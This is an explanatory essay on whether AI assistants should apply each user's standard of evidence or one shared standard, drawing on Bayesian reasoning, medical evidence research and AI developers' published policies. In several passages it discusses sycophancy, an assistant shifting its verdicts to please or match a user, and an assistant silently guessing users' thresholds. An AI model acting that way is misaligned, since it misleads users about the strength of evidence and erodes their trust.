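# Should an AI assistant adopt each user's standard of evidence or hold one standard for everyone?

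## What an evidential standard is and which parts of it an assistant could change

An evidential standard is a person's rule for what counts as evidence, how much each piece counts, and how much is enough to treat a claim as known. Suppose two people ask an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, whether a herbal supplement helps with insomnia. Ruth has a friend who took it and slept better within a week, and she considers that enough evidence. Omar wants randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign the treatment by chance and compare the people who got it with those who did not. The assistant has the same information about the supplement in both conversations. It could tell Ruth that the supplement works and tell Omar that nobody has shown that it does, or it could give them both the same verdict.

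How much that choice matters depends on how the two answers differ, and we need a few terms from probability theory to explain the difference.

### Credence, weight and threshold

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Here, an assistant's credence means the probability it would give for the claim if asked. This definition leaves open the separate dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs in the full sense.

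The evidential weight of a piece of evidence is how far it should move a person's credence in a claim. A common measure of this weight is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If Ruth would be equally likely to hear her friend's story whether or not the supplement works, the ratio is 1 and the story should not move her credence. The ratio also covers which evidence counts, since someone who refuses to count stories is in effect giving every story a ratio of 1.

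The arithmetic runs on odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

- old odds = old credence / (1 − old credence)
- new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds
- new credence = new odds / (1 + new odds)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes another measure of weight, the probability ratio, which is the number that multiplies the old probability to give the new one. That number depends on where a person starts, since no evidence can triple a credence of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is more convenient for comparing standards because two people can agree on it while disagreeing about the supplement.

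A threshold is the credence above which someone is willing to call a claim known. The idea comes from a debate about belief, in which the philosopher Richard Foley gave the name "Lockean thesis" to the view that believing something outright means having a credence in it above some cut-off short of certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes several versions of the thesis. The cut-off could be the same for all rational people in all circumstances, vary from person to person with how bold they are in forming beliefs, or shift with the context. The entry's examples are 0.51, which is very permissive, and the stricter 0.95 and 0.99. Knowledge requires more than belief (truth, at the least), so someone whose credence in a claim is above their threshold may call it known without actually knowing it.

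A well-known weakness of thresholds is that claims can each pass even when they are unlikely to all be true. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, so a person with a threshold of 0.95 should believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one of them will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a larger lottery. Ordinary claims have a milder version of the problem. Ten independent claims with a credence of 0.85 each have only about a 0.20 chance of all being true, so a user with a threshold of 0.80 could collect ten "known" facts from an assistant and be wrong to rely on all of them at once.

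A cut-off may also leave out the kind of evidence behind a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lara Buchak's argument about a parked car hit by a bus at night. In one version, the blue company runs 90% of the buses in the area. In the other, the two local companies run equal numbers, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says the bus was blue. The credence that the bus was blue is 0.9 in both versions, but only the witness's report connects the belief to the accident through a chain of causes, and courts do not convict on bare statistics. If Buchak is right, the kind of evidence matters as well as the credence it produces, so a standard with only weights and a threshold is a simplification. It is still useful because it separates changing the weights from changing the threshold, which are easy to confuse.

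### What could differ between Ruth's answer and Omar's

An assistant could vary at least four things from one user to the next, and only two of them belong to the evidential standard.

| What varies with the user | Assistant's credence | Verdict ("known" or "not known") | Change of standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold for "known" | Same | Can differ | Yes |
| The weight given to a kind of evidence | Differs | Can differ | Yes |
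| Which evidence the answer shows | Same | Same | No |
| The wording | Same | Same | No |

Showing Omar the trials and Ruth some case histories is a choice about presentation, as long as the assistant has weighed all the evidence in the same way for both. An assistant that showed Ruth only favourable stories would still mislead her, even though its own standard hadn't changed. Wording covers vocabulary, length, tone and how much of the statistics to explain. It isn't entirely separate from the threshold, because words such as "promising", "well supported" and "proven" imply different strengths of evidence. If the assistant tells Ruth that the supplement "helps" and Omar that it "may help", it has changed the threshold as well as the wording.

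An assistant could adapt only the threshold to each user. Suppose it has reviewed all the available evidence on the supplement and has a credence of 0.85 that the supplement works. Ruth's threshold is 0.80 and Omar's is 0.95, so the assistant tells Ruth that the claim is known and tells Omar that it is not. If either of them asked how likely the supplement is to work, the assistant would answer 0.85.

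So the two verdicts reflect the same view of the supplement but differ in how much risk of error they allow in a claim called "known". Suppose the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that about 85 in 100 of the claims it gives a credence of 0.85 are true. Then a claim it calls "known" could have up to a one in five chance of being false when it is talking to Ruth, but at most a one in twenty chance when it is talking to Omar. Each might have good reasons for their setting, such as how much harm a mistake in either direction would do them. But the word "known" alone doesn't show which setting the assistant used, so if Ruth and Omar compare notes, it will seem to them that the assistant has contradicted itself.

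Changing the weights instead alters how far each piece of evidence moves the assistant's credence. Suppose the assistant has seen very little evidence, has a credence of 0.10 that the supplement works, and then reads one anecdote. Its prior odds are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.111. If it gives the anecdote a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the odds rise to 0.133 and the credence rises only slightly, to 0.118. If it adopts Ruth's ratio of 3 for such stories, the odds rise to 0.333 and the credence to 0.25.

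Neither figure comes near anyone's threshold, so the verdict is still "not known" for both users. But the assistant's estimate has changed because of who was asking. The gap also compounds with each independent story. Four stories raise the credence from 0.10 to 0.90 at Ruth's ratio, past her threshold of 0.80, but only to about 0.19 at a ratio of 1.2, where reaching 0.80 would take twenty. An assistant that used Ruth's weights would therefore give her a different probability as well as a different verdict, and every recommendation that depends on the probability would change too.

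### Why one story is usually weak evidence, and when it is strong

The ratios of 1.2 and 3 are invented for the example, but a likelihood ratio isn't purely a matter of taste. It compares how often such a story would turn up if the remedy worked with how often it would if the remedy did nothing, and much medical research bears on that comparison.

Most stories about remedies have a low ratio because people get better for many other reasons. Redelmeier and Shafir (2024), in *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, list rest, the body's own regulation, immunity, the placebo effect (improvement that comes from the experience of being treated) and chance. They also include regression to the mean, because people tend to try a doubtful treatment when they feel at their worst, and are then most likely to improve. Patients' own reports are also imperfect measurements. *Why do ineffective treatments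 seem helpful?*, a review of the psychology involved, describes how patients who want or expect a treatment to work read ambiguous symptoms as improvement.

Redelmeier and Shafir also tested how people respond to improvement of this kind. They gave each participant one short scenario, in which a patient's symptoms had either improved slightly or stayed the same, and asked whether the patient should continue the treatment. One patient was taking a sugar powder for irregular insomnia. When she slept better the next week, 83 of 100 participants advised her to continue, against 17 of 100 when her sleep was unchanged. In another scenario, a balding man was using horse shampoo, and participants were told that researchers typically agree it does not promote hair growth. Still, 65% recommended continuing if his hair seemed better, against 7% if it did not. Participants were giving recommendations,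 not credences, and it can be sensible to continue something cheap and harmless on thin evidence. But such large differences suggest that many people treat improvement after a treatment as much stronger evidence than it is.

The stories that reach people may also be unrepresentative. De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with results from clinical trials of the diet. After about six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93%) reported losing 10 kg or more. In the trial that supplied individual data, 19 of 71 participants (27%) had lost that much. The trial enrolled only premenopausal women who were overweight or obese, and they also met with a dietitian, which should if anything have helped them lose more weight than the reviewers. Fake reviews are another possible explanation,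 but de Barra and colleagues found the distortion in every period from 1996 to 2012, and they would expect paid reviews to come in bursts. Their preferred explanation is that people with good results are more likely to talk about them.

This lowers the likelihood ratio, as a made-up case shows. Suppose 60 in 100 users sleep better within a week if the supplement works, and 40 in 100 do if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for learning that a randomly chosen user improved is 60/40, or 1.5. But if users who improved are ten times as likely to talk about their results as those who didn't, about 94 in 100 of the stories people hear will be success stories if the supplement works, and about 87 in 100 if it doesn't. The ratio for a success story is then only 1.08, so the story Ruth heard from her friend is very weak evidence even if it is honest and accurate.

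A single case can sometimes be strong evidence that a treatment worked. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, a technique called the "mother's kiss", and the bead came loose in less than ten seconds. It hadn't moved for the previous two hours, which contain 720 ten-second periods, so if the blowing did nothing, the chance of the bead coming loose in just that period was about 1 in 720. The paper calculates a rate ratio of 1,440, meaning that the change came 1,440 times as fast with treatment as without it.

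A rate ratio is not a likelihood ratio, but the figures from Glasziou and colleagues allow a rough conversion. A small case series found that the technique worked in 15 of 19 children. If it works about that often, one success has a likelihood ratio of around 570, enough to raise a credence of 0.10 to 0.98. That ratio is probably too high because, as they point out, successes like this are published more easily than failures. Even at a tenth of that ratio, though, the story of the bead would be far stronger evidence than the story of the supplement.

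The difference is mostly in what would have happened without treatment. A stuck bead stays where it is, whereas a cold goes away by itself, and conditions such as eczema or depression fluctuate, so a single improvement may be hard to distinguish from normal variation. As a rule of thumb, Glasziou and colleagues suggest that rate ratios above 10 very probably reflect a real effect, though they concede that the exact threshold is a matter of judgement. They also mention hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where relative risks of around 2 in non-randomised studies badly misled doctors. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023) argue in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* that a randomised control group can add nothing if the outcome without treatment is practically certain.

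Harms can also show up clearly in one person. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, identify four kinds of adverse drug reaction that a single well-documented case can establish:

- a deposit in the body that consists of the drug itself or of what the body turns it into
- an injury whose location or pattern points to the drug
- damage or dysfunction that a physical or chemical test can trace to the drug
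- an infection with the same organism that the product contained

A urinary stone made almost entirely of the drug triamterene is an example of a deposit. It could not have formed in someone who never took the drug, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is close to zero and the ratio is very large. A stone with only traces of triamterene would not qualify, because the drug might have settled on a stone that was already there.

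Repetition also strengthens evidence. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* ranks a reaction that stops when the patient comes off a drug and returns when the patient takes it again among the strongest evidence of causation in drug safety. A reaction that only stops is weaker evidence, since the symptom may come and go in cycles. Aronson and Hauben add that the evidence is stronger still if the patient doesn't know when the drug has been reintroduced. Ruth's friend could try something similar by having someone else swap the supplement for a dummy pill every other week, and her story would then deserve much more weight.

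How much weight an anecdote deserves therefore depends on the case. A user who goes by people's experience will do well with the bead and badly with the supplement, and a user who accepts only trials will do the reverse. An assistant that adopted either rule wholesale would sometimes copy the user's error. Adopting a user's threshold wouldn't introduce such errors into the estimate, because a threshold isn't a belief about beads or supplements.

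### Standards that users state and standards that assistants infer

An assistant can apply Ruth's or Omar's standard only if it has some idea what that standard is. The user may have stated it. Omar might write "count only randomised trials", which sets a weight, or "tell me something is true only if you're nearly certain", which sets a threshold, at least roughly. Or the assistant may infer the standard from the user's earlier conversations, profession or phrasing.

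In *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) discuss both stated and inferred standards. They collected 128 custom instructions, standing requests that users write for ChatGPT or Claude, from Reddit, and found people asking in many different ways for control over sources, hedging and the range of viewpoints. They propose replacing these improvised instructions with explicit settings. Their formal model includes a number from 0 to 1 for how a user balances error against ignorance, where 0 means avoiding false statements above all and 1 means covering as much as possible. A higher number corresponds roughly to a lower threshold for evidence, but it doesn't show how much weight the user gives a friend's story. They also propose "adaptive personalization", software that would learn a user's consistent patterns and suggest refinements to the settings while leaving the user in control.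 They warn that tailoring answers to preferences at the expense of all else can lead to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy.

The difference matters because it affects whether the user can catch the assistant's mistake. Omar knows what he asked for and can object if the answer ignores it. Ruth only mentioned her friend's story, and she may have done so to make conversation or because she doubted it. If the assistant assumes that stories are enough evidence for her and tells her the supplement works, she can't know that the answer relied on a guess about her.

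There are three main positions on what the assistant should do:

- It should adopt the user's standard, which means calling a claim known or not known, in its own voice, by the threshold or the weights that the user applies.
- It should hold a fixed standard, one set of weights and thresholds for every user, which may still differ between subjects such as medicine and history.
- It should form a single judgement with a single set of weights and then report it relative to the standard the user has stated, as in "by the test you set, this is not established".

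## The case for adopting the user's standard

People who want assistants to adapt to users' standards complain that current products give everyone roughly the same default, whatever they need from an answer. Clark and colleagues turned that complaint into a formal model, the Epistemic Alignment Framework. Their model is a good place to start because it separates several things that a user might want an assistant to match, though they don't go as far as saying that an assistant should use each user's own threshold for calling a claim known.

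### The Epistemic Alignment Framework

The framework describes each user by a profile with three parts:

- a number from 0 to 1 for how the user trades error against ignorance
- an ordering of possible responses, which records which answers the user would prefer to which others
- a set of yes-or-no choices about features that help the user decide how far to rely on an answer, such as citations

The number is based on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's distinction between error, where an inquiry leaves a person with false beliefs, and ignorance, where it leaves them without true ones. Clark and colleagues compare error to false positives in statistics and ignorance to false negatives.

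The assistant has a profile of the same shape. The two are misaligned when

d(user's profile, assistant's profile) > θ

where d is the distance between the profiles and θ is the largest acceptable gap. Clark and colleagues don't specify how to calculate d. If Omar's error setting is 0.1 and the assistant's is 0.5, the gap on that setting is 0.4, but there is no obvious way to add a disagreement about citations to it. So the formula states the problem without yet giving anyone a way to measure it.

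Only one of the three parts, the number, bears directly on a threshold. The yes-or-no choices are mostly about presentation, and the ordering could cover almost anything because it ranks whole answers. Ruth might prefer answers that include case histories, or whichever answer says that her supplement works, and the ordering would record both preferences in the same way. The warning about sycophancy applies here. Clark and colleagues add that serving preferences regardless of the consequences could weaken safeguards against harmful content. They describe the goal as "bidirectional" alignment, in which the system adapts to what people ask for and people adapt to what the system can do.

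The framework also lists ten challenges, or things users struggle to specify, such as when the assistant should decline to answer or how much it should hedge. To see whether real users care about them, Clark and colleagues searched Reddit forums about AI assistants for posts from the previous two years on custom instructions or personalisation. They took the direct replies of more than 100 characters and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick out those that contained an actual instruction, which produced the 128 examples. GPT-4o then labelled the challenges each one addressed, and two human experts checked the labels, with close agreement (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Of the instructions, 92.1% addressed at least one challenge and 80.3% addressed several.

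These figures suggest that people who write custom instructions want control over how an assistant handles evidence, but they don't show whether those people want it to be stricter or laxer. The labels record only an instruction's topic, so requests for more hedging and requests for less would both count under "hedging language". The appendix gives two sample instructions for each challenge. At least three of the twenty call for more rigour: one tells the assistant to admit when it can't answer with high confidence, another to say "I don't know" about events after its training data ends, and a third to give credible citations for every claim. None tells it to accept weaker evidence. The closest is "Avoid Morality Advice and Qualifiers", but someone could want fewer qualifiers without wanting a lower standard of evidence.

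Twenty illustrations can't establish a ratio, and people who post their custom instructions on Reddit are probably more technical than most users. But if the pattern held more widely, most explicit requests for adapted standards would come from people like Omar.

Clark and colleagues also reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and published policies from early 2025. Both companies let users write instructions in ordinary language, but neither offered separate controls for citation standards or uncertainty, or a way to check whether an answer had followed the instructions. The proposed interface would combine the software that suggests refinements with settings that persist between sessions, notes on how the settings affected each answer, and guidance on each setting's trade-offs. If the notes showed Ruth and Omar which threshold lay behind the word "known" in each answer, their two verdicts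 would no longer look contradictory.

### Answers that the listener can use

An answer informs someone only if it changes what they believe, and people change their beliefs in response to evidence they accept. Suppose Omar gives every personal story a likelihood ratio of 1. If the assistant offers forty users' reports of better sleep as evidence that the supplement works, it gives him no reason to change his belief. A trial might likewise fail to persuade Ruth if she thinks the manufacturer paid for a favourable result.

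So far, this only supports choosing which evidence to show, which leaves the assistant's own standard alone. The argument goes further with the word "known", because listeners may interpret it by their own thresholds. Suppose the assistant applies a fixed threshold of 0.90 to everyone:

- It has a credence of 0.92 in some claim, so it tells Omar that the claim is known. Omar's threshold is 0.95, so he assumes that the risk of error is at most one in twenty, when it is about one in twelve.
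- It has a credence of 0.85 in another claim, so it tells Ruth that the claim is not known. Her threshold is 0.80, so she assumes that the credence is lower than that and drops a claim that she would have accepted if she had seen the number.

An assistant that honestly applies one standard of evidence to everyone can mislead both a user whose standard is stricter and a user whose standard is looser, in opposite directions. It would avoid both mistakes by using each user's own standard.

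This is a good argument if people do hear "known" in that way, but they may not. Ruth might assume that the assistant is using its own standard, as she probably would with a doctor, and philosophers disagree about whether the standard for "know" shifts with the conversation. The assistant could also solve the problem without adopting anyone's threshold by telling them both "about 85% likely".

The communication argument doesn't support adopting a user's weights. Ruth has already counted her friend's story once. If the assistant uses her ratio of 3 for that story in reaching its verdict, she may treat the verdict as independent confirmation and count the story again. Counting the story once raises a starting credence of 0.10 to 0.25, and counting it twice raises it to 0.50.

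### Whose risk of error it is

The argument from autonomy is that how much risk of error to bear in one's own beliefs is one's own affair. Some simple decision theory shows why it has force. Let *a* be the cost to Ruth of accepting a claim that turns out to be false, and *b* the cost of rejecting one that turns out to be true. If her credence is *p*, accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *b*. She does better by accepting it when

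*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a false belief would be four times as bad for Ruth as a missed truth, her threshold should be 4/5, or 0.80. If it would be nineteen times as bad for Omar, his should be 19/20, or 0.95. The assistant may know far more than either of them about the supplement, but it doesn't know how much a wasted purchase or another month of bad sleep would matter to them. On this view, an assistant that holds everyone to 0.95 has decided for Ruth how to weigh two kinds of mistake she will have to live with, so it isn't neutral.

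Two recent papers support the claim that defaults aren't neutral. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) points out that default instructions, tone and response formats affect whether a statement comes across as advice, evidence or command, and that an authoritative style can change how much people rely on an answer even when its content stays the same. *Position* (2026) compares AI assistants with search engines, which left users to compare sources for themselves. An assistant searches, evaluates and summarises in one step, which hides how it selected and weighted the evidence. The paper describes this as a transfer of "epistemic agency" from the user to the system.

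But an assistant that guessed Ruth's threshold and applied it without telling her would be hiding just as much. *Beyond Epistemia* argues that users should be able to compare claims with the evidence, ask for other interpretations and explain why they accept a claim or suspend judgement, rather than only accept or reject what the machine proposes. That favours letting Ruth see and set the threshold over having the assistant infer it for her.

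The debate about AI agents that act for people offers a close parallel. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whether such an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk. They imagine Nate and Kate, who both much prefer a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations to a mediocre one that does, and who agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the better place. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the safe option. They agree about the facts and about how good each dinner would be but differ in their attitude to risk, much as Ruth and Omar could agree on 0.85 and still differ about whether to call the claim known. Differences in attitude to risk are common. In one set of lottery experiments that the paper reviews, 56–81% of participants avoided risk, 13–29% were neutral and 6–15% sought it out. These experiments measured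 attitudes to money, though, and attitudes to false beliefs may be distributed differently.

Clatterbuck and colleagues think the answer depends on the agent's role. Lawyers and personal assistants represent their clients, so copying the client's attitude to risk is the most plausible policy for an AI in that role. Doctors and travel agents help people without representing them, and the paper leaves open which policy suits an AI of that kind. An assistant that answers Ruth's question about a supplement seems closer to the doctor. If Omar sent it to read fifty papers and report what they had established, it would be closer to a representative, because it would be doing his research in his place and he could reasonably expect it to use his criteria.

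Even a representative shouldn't follow its user in everything. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that a self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 mph over the speed limit, since other people share the road. The same goes for beliefs that affect other people. Ruth's threshold for treating her own insomnia is mostly her business, but when she judges whether the supplement is safe for her child, the child has a stake too. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, accordingly want AI systems to fit both individual and collective norms about knowledge, which could conflict when a user's threshold is unusually low.

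The autonomy argument also concerns what Ruth may believe, and it doesn't establish what the assistant should assert. If the assistant tells her "this is not known", she remains free to believe that the supplement works. Her right to reach her own conclusions doesn't obviously include a right to hear the assistant endorse them. Clatterbuck and colleagues make a similar point about a financial adviser, who can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help him do it. Someone who thinks the assistant should use Ruth's threshold needs a further reason, and the communication argument may provide one if Ruth would otherwise misunderstand "not known".

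### Experience that experts discount

Respect for autonomy supports letting users decide how much evidence is enough. The best argument for also letting them influence how much each kind of evidence counts is that institutions sometimes give too little weight to people's reports of their own experience, and an assistant's default standard may do the same.

*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) uses the term for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. In one example, from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Ripley of murdering her fiancé, whose father dismisses her suspicion as "female intuition". Another example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, even though the evidence shows that the attacker led with his left fist and Robinson's left arm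 is disabled.

Other writers have extended the idea to AI. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) argues that models can amplify testimonial injustice because they pick up social biases in training, and *Equity Bias* (2026) argues that models trained on data from dominant groups systematically diminish marginalised voices. If these papers are right, a fixed standard could give some people's reports too little weight in every conversation, and no user could correct it.

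Long COVID is a real case in which patients were ahead of the experts. In February 2020, a joint report by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China put the median recovery time for mild COVID-19 at about two weeks. Callard and Perego (2021), in *How and why patients made Long Covid*, describe what happened next. (Both had the illness themselves, and Perego was the first to use the hashtag #LongCovid, so they are participants as well as historians.)

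| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Patients begin to share accounts of longer illness on social media |
| 11 May | An all-patient team publishes the first survey of prolonged symptoms |
| May | Maria Van Kerkhove, the WHO's technical lead on COVID-19, says there is "very little evidence" of persistent illness |
| 19 June | Van Kerkhove acknowledges lingering effects in some mild cases |
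| 9 July | Anthony Fauci, a leading US government adviser, cites anecdotes and online chat groups as evidence of a post-viral syndrome |
| 9 July | A journal article reports that 87.4% of hospitalised patients still had at least one symptom 60 days after onset |

According to *Accessing care for Long Covid*, by March 2023 about 1.9 million people in the UK reported symptoms lasting at least four weeks. A user who gave a lot of weight to patients' reports in May 2020 was therefore right earlier than one who waited for journal articles.

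However, the reports were much better evidence that some people stay ill for months than of how many do. If every mild case cleared up within a few weeks, it would be hard to explain why thousands of people were describing months of illness. Some of them had never had a test and might have been ill with something else, but the likelihood ratio for "some people stay ill for months" was still high. The patient survey put the chance of full recovery by day 50 at less than 20%, but a survey of prolonged symptoms will mostly attract people who have them, much as the Atkins reviews attracted people who had lost weight. *Persistent symptoms after Covid-19* (Ladds, Rushforth and colleagues, 2020) put the share of patients with symptoms beyond three to four weeks at about 10%. An assistant that had adopted all of the patients' weights would have been right that the illness existed, but could have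 badly frightened someone who had just caught the virus and wanted to know her chances.

The long COVID patients needed doctors to give their reports more weight, which means correcting the standard for everyone rather than giving patients their own. They ran surveys and used figures from a large symptom-tracking app to show how common the problem was. Paul Garner, a professor of infectious diseases, published an account of his own seven-week illness in the *British Medical Journal*, and other patients took it to medical appointments to convince their doctors. An assistant that adopted each user's standard would not have helped them do this, because it would have told the patients that long COVID was real and told a doctor who accepted only formal studies that nobody had established it.

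Fricker's account also supports a common standard. She says that a hearer must match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, and that obligation is the same whatever threshold either of them holds. An assistant would not remedy the injustice to Marge by applying her standard when she asked about Ripley and the father's when he asked.

It is also unclear how much of the delay was injustice in Fricker's sense, since she excludes innocent mistakes. *The Long or the Post of It?* lists several explanations for the slow recognition of long COVID, including too little research on outcomes across the population and a focus on life-threatening cases during an emergency, neither of which requires prejudice. But Callard and Perego report that some doctors attributed patients' symptoms to anxiety, that patients of colour and disabled patients were at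 particular risk of this, and that patients with professional standing, like Garner, were taken seriously more easily. Whether or not prejudice is the cause, the remedy for an assistant's designers is much the same. If the default gives a kind of report too little weight, they should increase that weight.

The remaining argument is that correcting a default takes time. Between March and July 2020, a user who could tell the assistant to take patients' reports more seriously would have had better answers about whether long illness was possible. Such a setting is useful because nobody knows in advance where the default is wrong. But users who misplace their confidence in a set of stories could use it just as easily, and in the spring of 2020 it wasn't easy to tell the two groups apart.

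### Whether stricter standards are harmless

Some people would accept half of the adopter's position. They would let Omar raise the assistant's standard, because at worst he would hear "not known" more often, but they wouldn't let Ruth lower it, because she would then hear more false claims described as known.

Those who favor adopting the user's standard reply that needless doubt keeps people from holding true beliefs. Suppose a well-calibrated assistant answers 200 questions and is 85% confident in 100 of its answers and 97% confident in the other 100.

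| Threshold | Claims it calls known | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 182 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 97 | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 avoids 15 false beliefs but gives up 85 true ones. Omar considers a false belief nineteen times as bad as a missed truth, so the higher threshold is better for him (15 × 19 = 285, against 85). Ruth considers a false belief only four times as bad, so forcing Omar's threshold on her would leave her worse off by her own standard (15 × 4 = 60, against 85).

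A high threshold isn't always the cautious choice. Suppose Ruth asks whether a supplement she takes damages the liver, and the assistant is 85% confident that it does. If the assistant requires 95% confidence, it will answer "not known", and she may keep taking the supplement. Someone who wants to keep believing a habit is safe can demand near-certainty before accepting that it does harm. Whether a strict standard protects people depends on which claim it applies to and what they will do if the answer is "not known".

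The reply doesn't show that believing too much and believing too little are equally bad for other people. If the assistant tells Ruth that something is known, she may repeat it to a friend who has Omar's threshold, and the friend will think it is better supported than it is. If Omar fails to believe something true, the error is more likely to affect only him, unless other people depend on his judgement, as patients depended on their doctors' judgement in 2020.

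The reply is also about thresholds, and strictness about how much weight to give evidence needs a different defence. A user who gives every case report a likelihood ratio of 1 is misjudging the strength of the evidence, rather than choosing to accept some ignorance to avoid error.

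## The case for one standard for every user

The documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish on how they want their assistants to behave both lean towards a fixed standard. Neither company was writing specifically about standards of evidence, so we need to be careful about how much we take their rules to require.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

In the "Don't be sycophantic" section of the April 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI wrote that the factual aspects of an answer to an objective question "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". If users add their own view, the assistant may acknowledge it or sympathise with the reasons for it, but it shouldn't change its stance solely to agree. OpenAI kept this clause word for word in the October 2025 version.

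The rules around the clause did change. In April, the honesty rule barred the assistant from misleading the user. By October, it also covered third parties and called for the assistant to be forthright about its confidence, especially where a reasonable user might find something surprising or consequential. OpenAI also added that the assistant may explain that a theory or practice lacks supporting factual evidence, as long as it doesn't try to persuade the user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

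In an example from the April version, a user doubts that the Earth is round because the horizon looks flat. The recommended answer is to agree that it does, explain that the Earth is too big for anyone on the ground to see the curve, and point out that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. The horizon would look flat from the ground whether the Earth was round or flat, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The assistant gives it almost no weight, even though the user gives it more, but also picks evidence the user could check by eye. If the user simply insists that the Earth is flat, the assistant answers that scientists disagree and that it isn't there to persuade anyone.

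The clause clearly rules out weighing evidence differently because of how someone asks. Suppose Ruth writes "My friend slept better on this, so it works, right?" and Omar writes "Does this work?" Ruth has mentioned a case that Omar hasn't, so the assistant's credence that it works could be very slightly higher in her conversation. But the assistant should give her story the same likelihood ratio as if Omar had told it.

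The clause's implications for thresholds are less clear. People who want the assistant to adapt would say that "known" expresses a tolerance for error as well as a fact about the supplement. Omar could also ask "Have randomised trials shown that this works?", a different question that may have a different correct answer. The clause is also only a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that explicit instructions can override defaults like truthfulness and objectivity, but that these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The clause therefore counts most heavily against standards that the assistant has guessed.

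OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested six of the company's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if the median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking had the highest pass rate at 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87%. Guo and Wolfe report improvements in honesty and transparency, among other areas. They also warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise.

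We can't learn much about sycophancy by itself from these results, which average fewer than three conversations per point. The test also grades each answer separately, so "known" for Ruth and "not known" for Omar might both pass. To find out whether an assistant applies one standard to everyone, researchers would have to ask it the same question as two different users and compare the verdicts.

### Calibration and shared trust

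Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have. Anthropic says that honesty includes being calibrated. It wants Claude's uncertainty to fit the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this puts Claude in tension with official scientific or government bodies. It also wants Claude to admit when it doesn't know something and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

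An assistant that holds one standard for everyone can still disagree with official bodies. In May 2020, an assistant that deferred to the WHO would have told everyone that there was very little evidence of persistent illness after COVID-19. A well-calibrated assistant could have considered thousands of patients' accounts and told everyone, including sceptical doctors, that some people were probably ill for months. It would have agreed with the patients on that point without adopting their standard. Official bodies usually have better evidence than their critics, so a calibrated assistant should seldom disagree with them.

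Calibration doesn't settle which threshold to use, though. An assistant could adjust what it calls "known" to each user's standard of evidence and still give perfectly calibrated probabilities.

Anthropic's argument about scale applies directly to giving people different verdicts on the same question. In game theory, a repeated game is one that the same players play many times, so a player who cheats now may lose the others' cooperation later. Anthropic argues that Claude is in an unusually repeated game because it talks to so many people, and that a dishonest answer that seems ethical in one conversation can severely damage trust in Claude. Suppose one person in 10,000 discovers that someone else heard a different verdict. A doctor with 2,000 patients would probably never have to explain herself. If an assistant answered the question for a million people, about 100 would find out, and anyone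 who read about one of those cases would have reason to doubt the answers they got from the same system.

But this follows only if users see the different verdicts as dishonest. If everyone knew that the assistant used each user's own standard to decide what to call "known", nobody would be surprised to find that it gave two users different verdicts. The scale argument therefore gives a developer a reason either to hold one standard or to tell users that the standard varies.

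### Two siblings compare notes

Suppose Ines and her brother Daniel are deciding whether to buy the supplement for their father, who sleeps badly. They ask the same assistant in separate conversations. The assistant has a credence of 0.85 that the supplement works, and it guesses that Ines's threshold is 0.80 and Daniel's is 0.95. So it tells Ines that the claim is known and Daniel that it is unproven. That evening they tell each other what the assistant said. Has it deceived either of them about what it believes?

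If Ines and Daniel each took the verdict to reflect their own threshold, the assistant misled neither of them. Ines correctly concluded that its credence was above 0.80, and Daniel correctly concluded that it was no higher than 0.95. By comparing answers, they could learn that the credence was between those figures, which neither of them knew alone.

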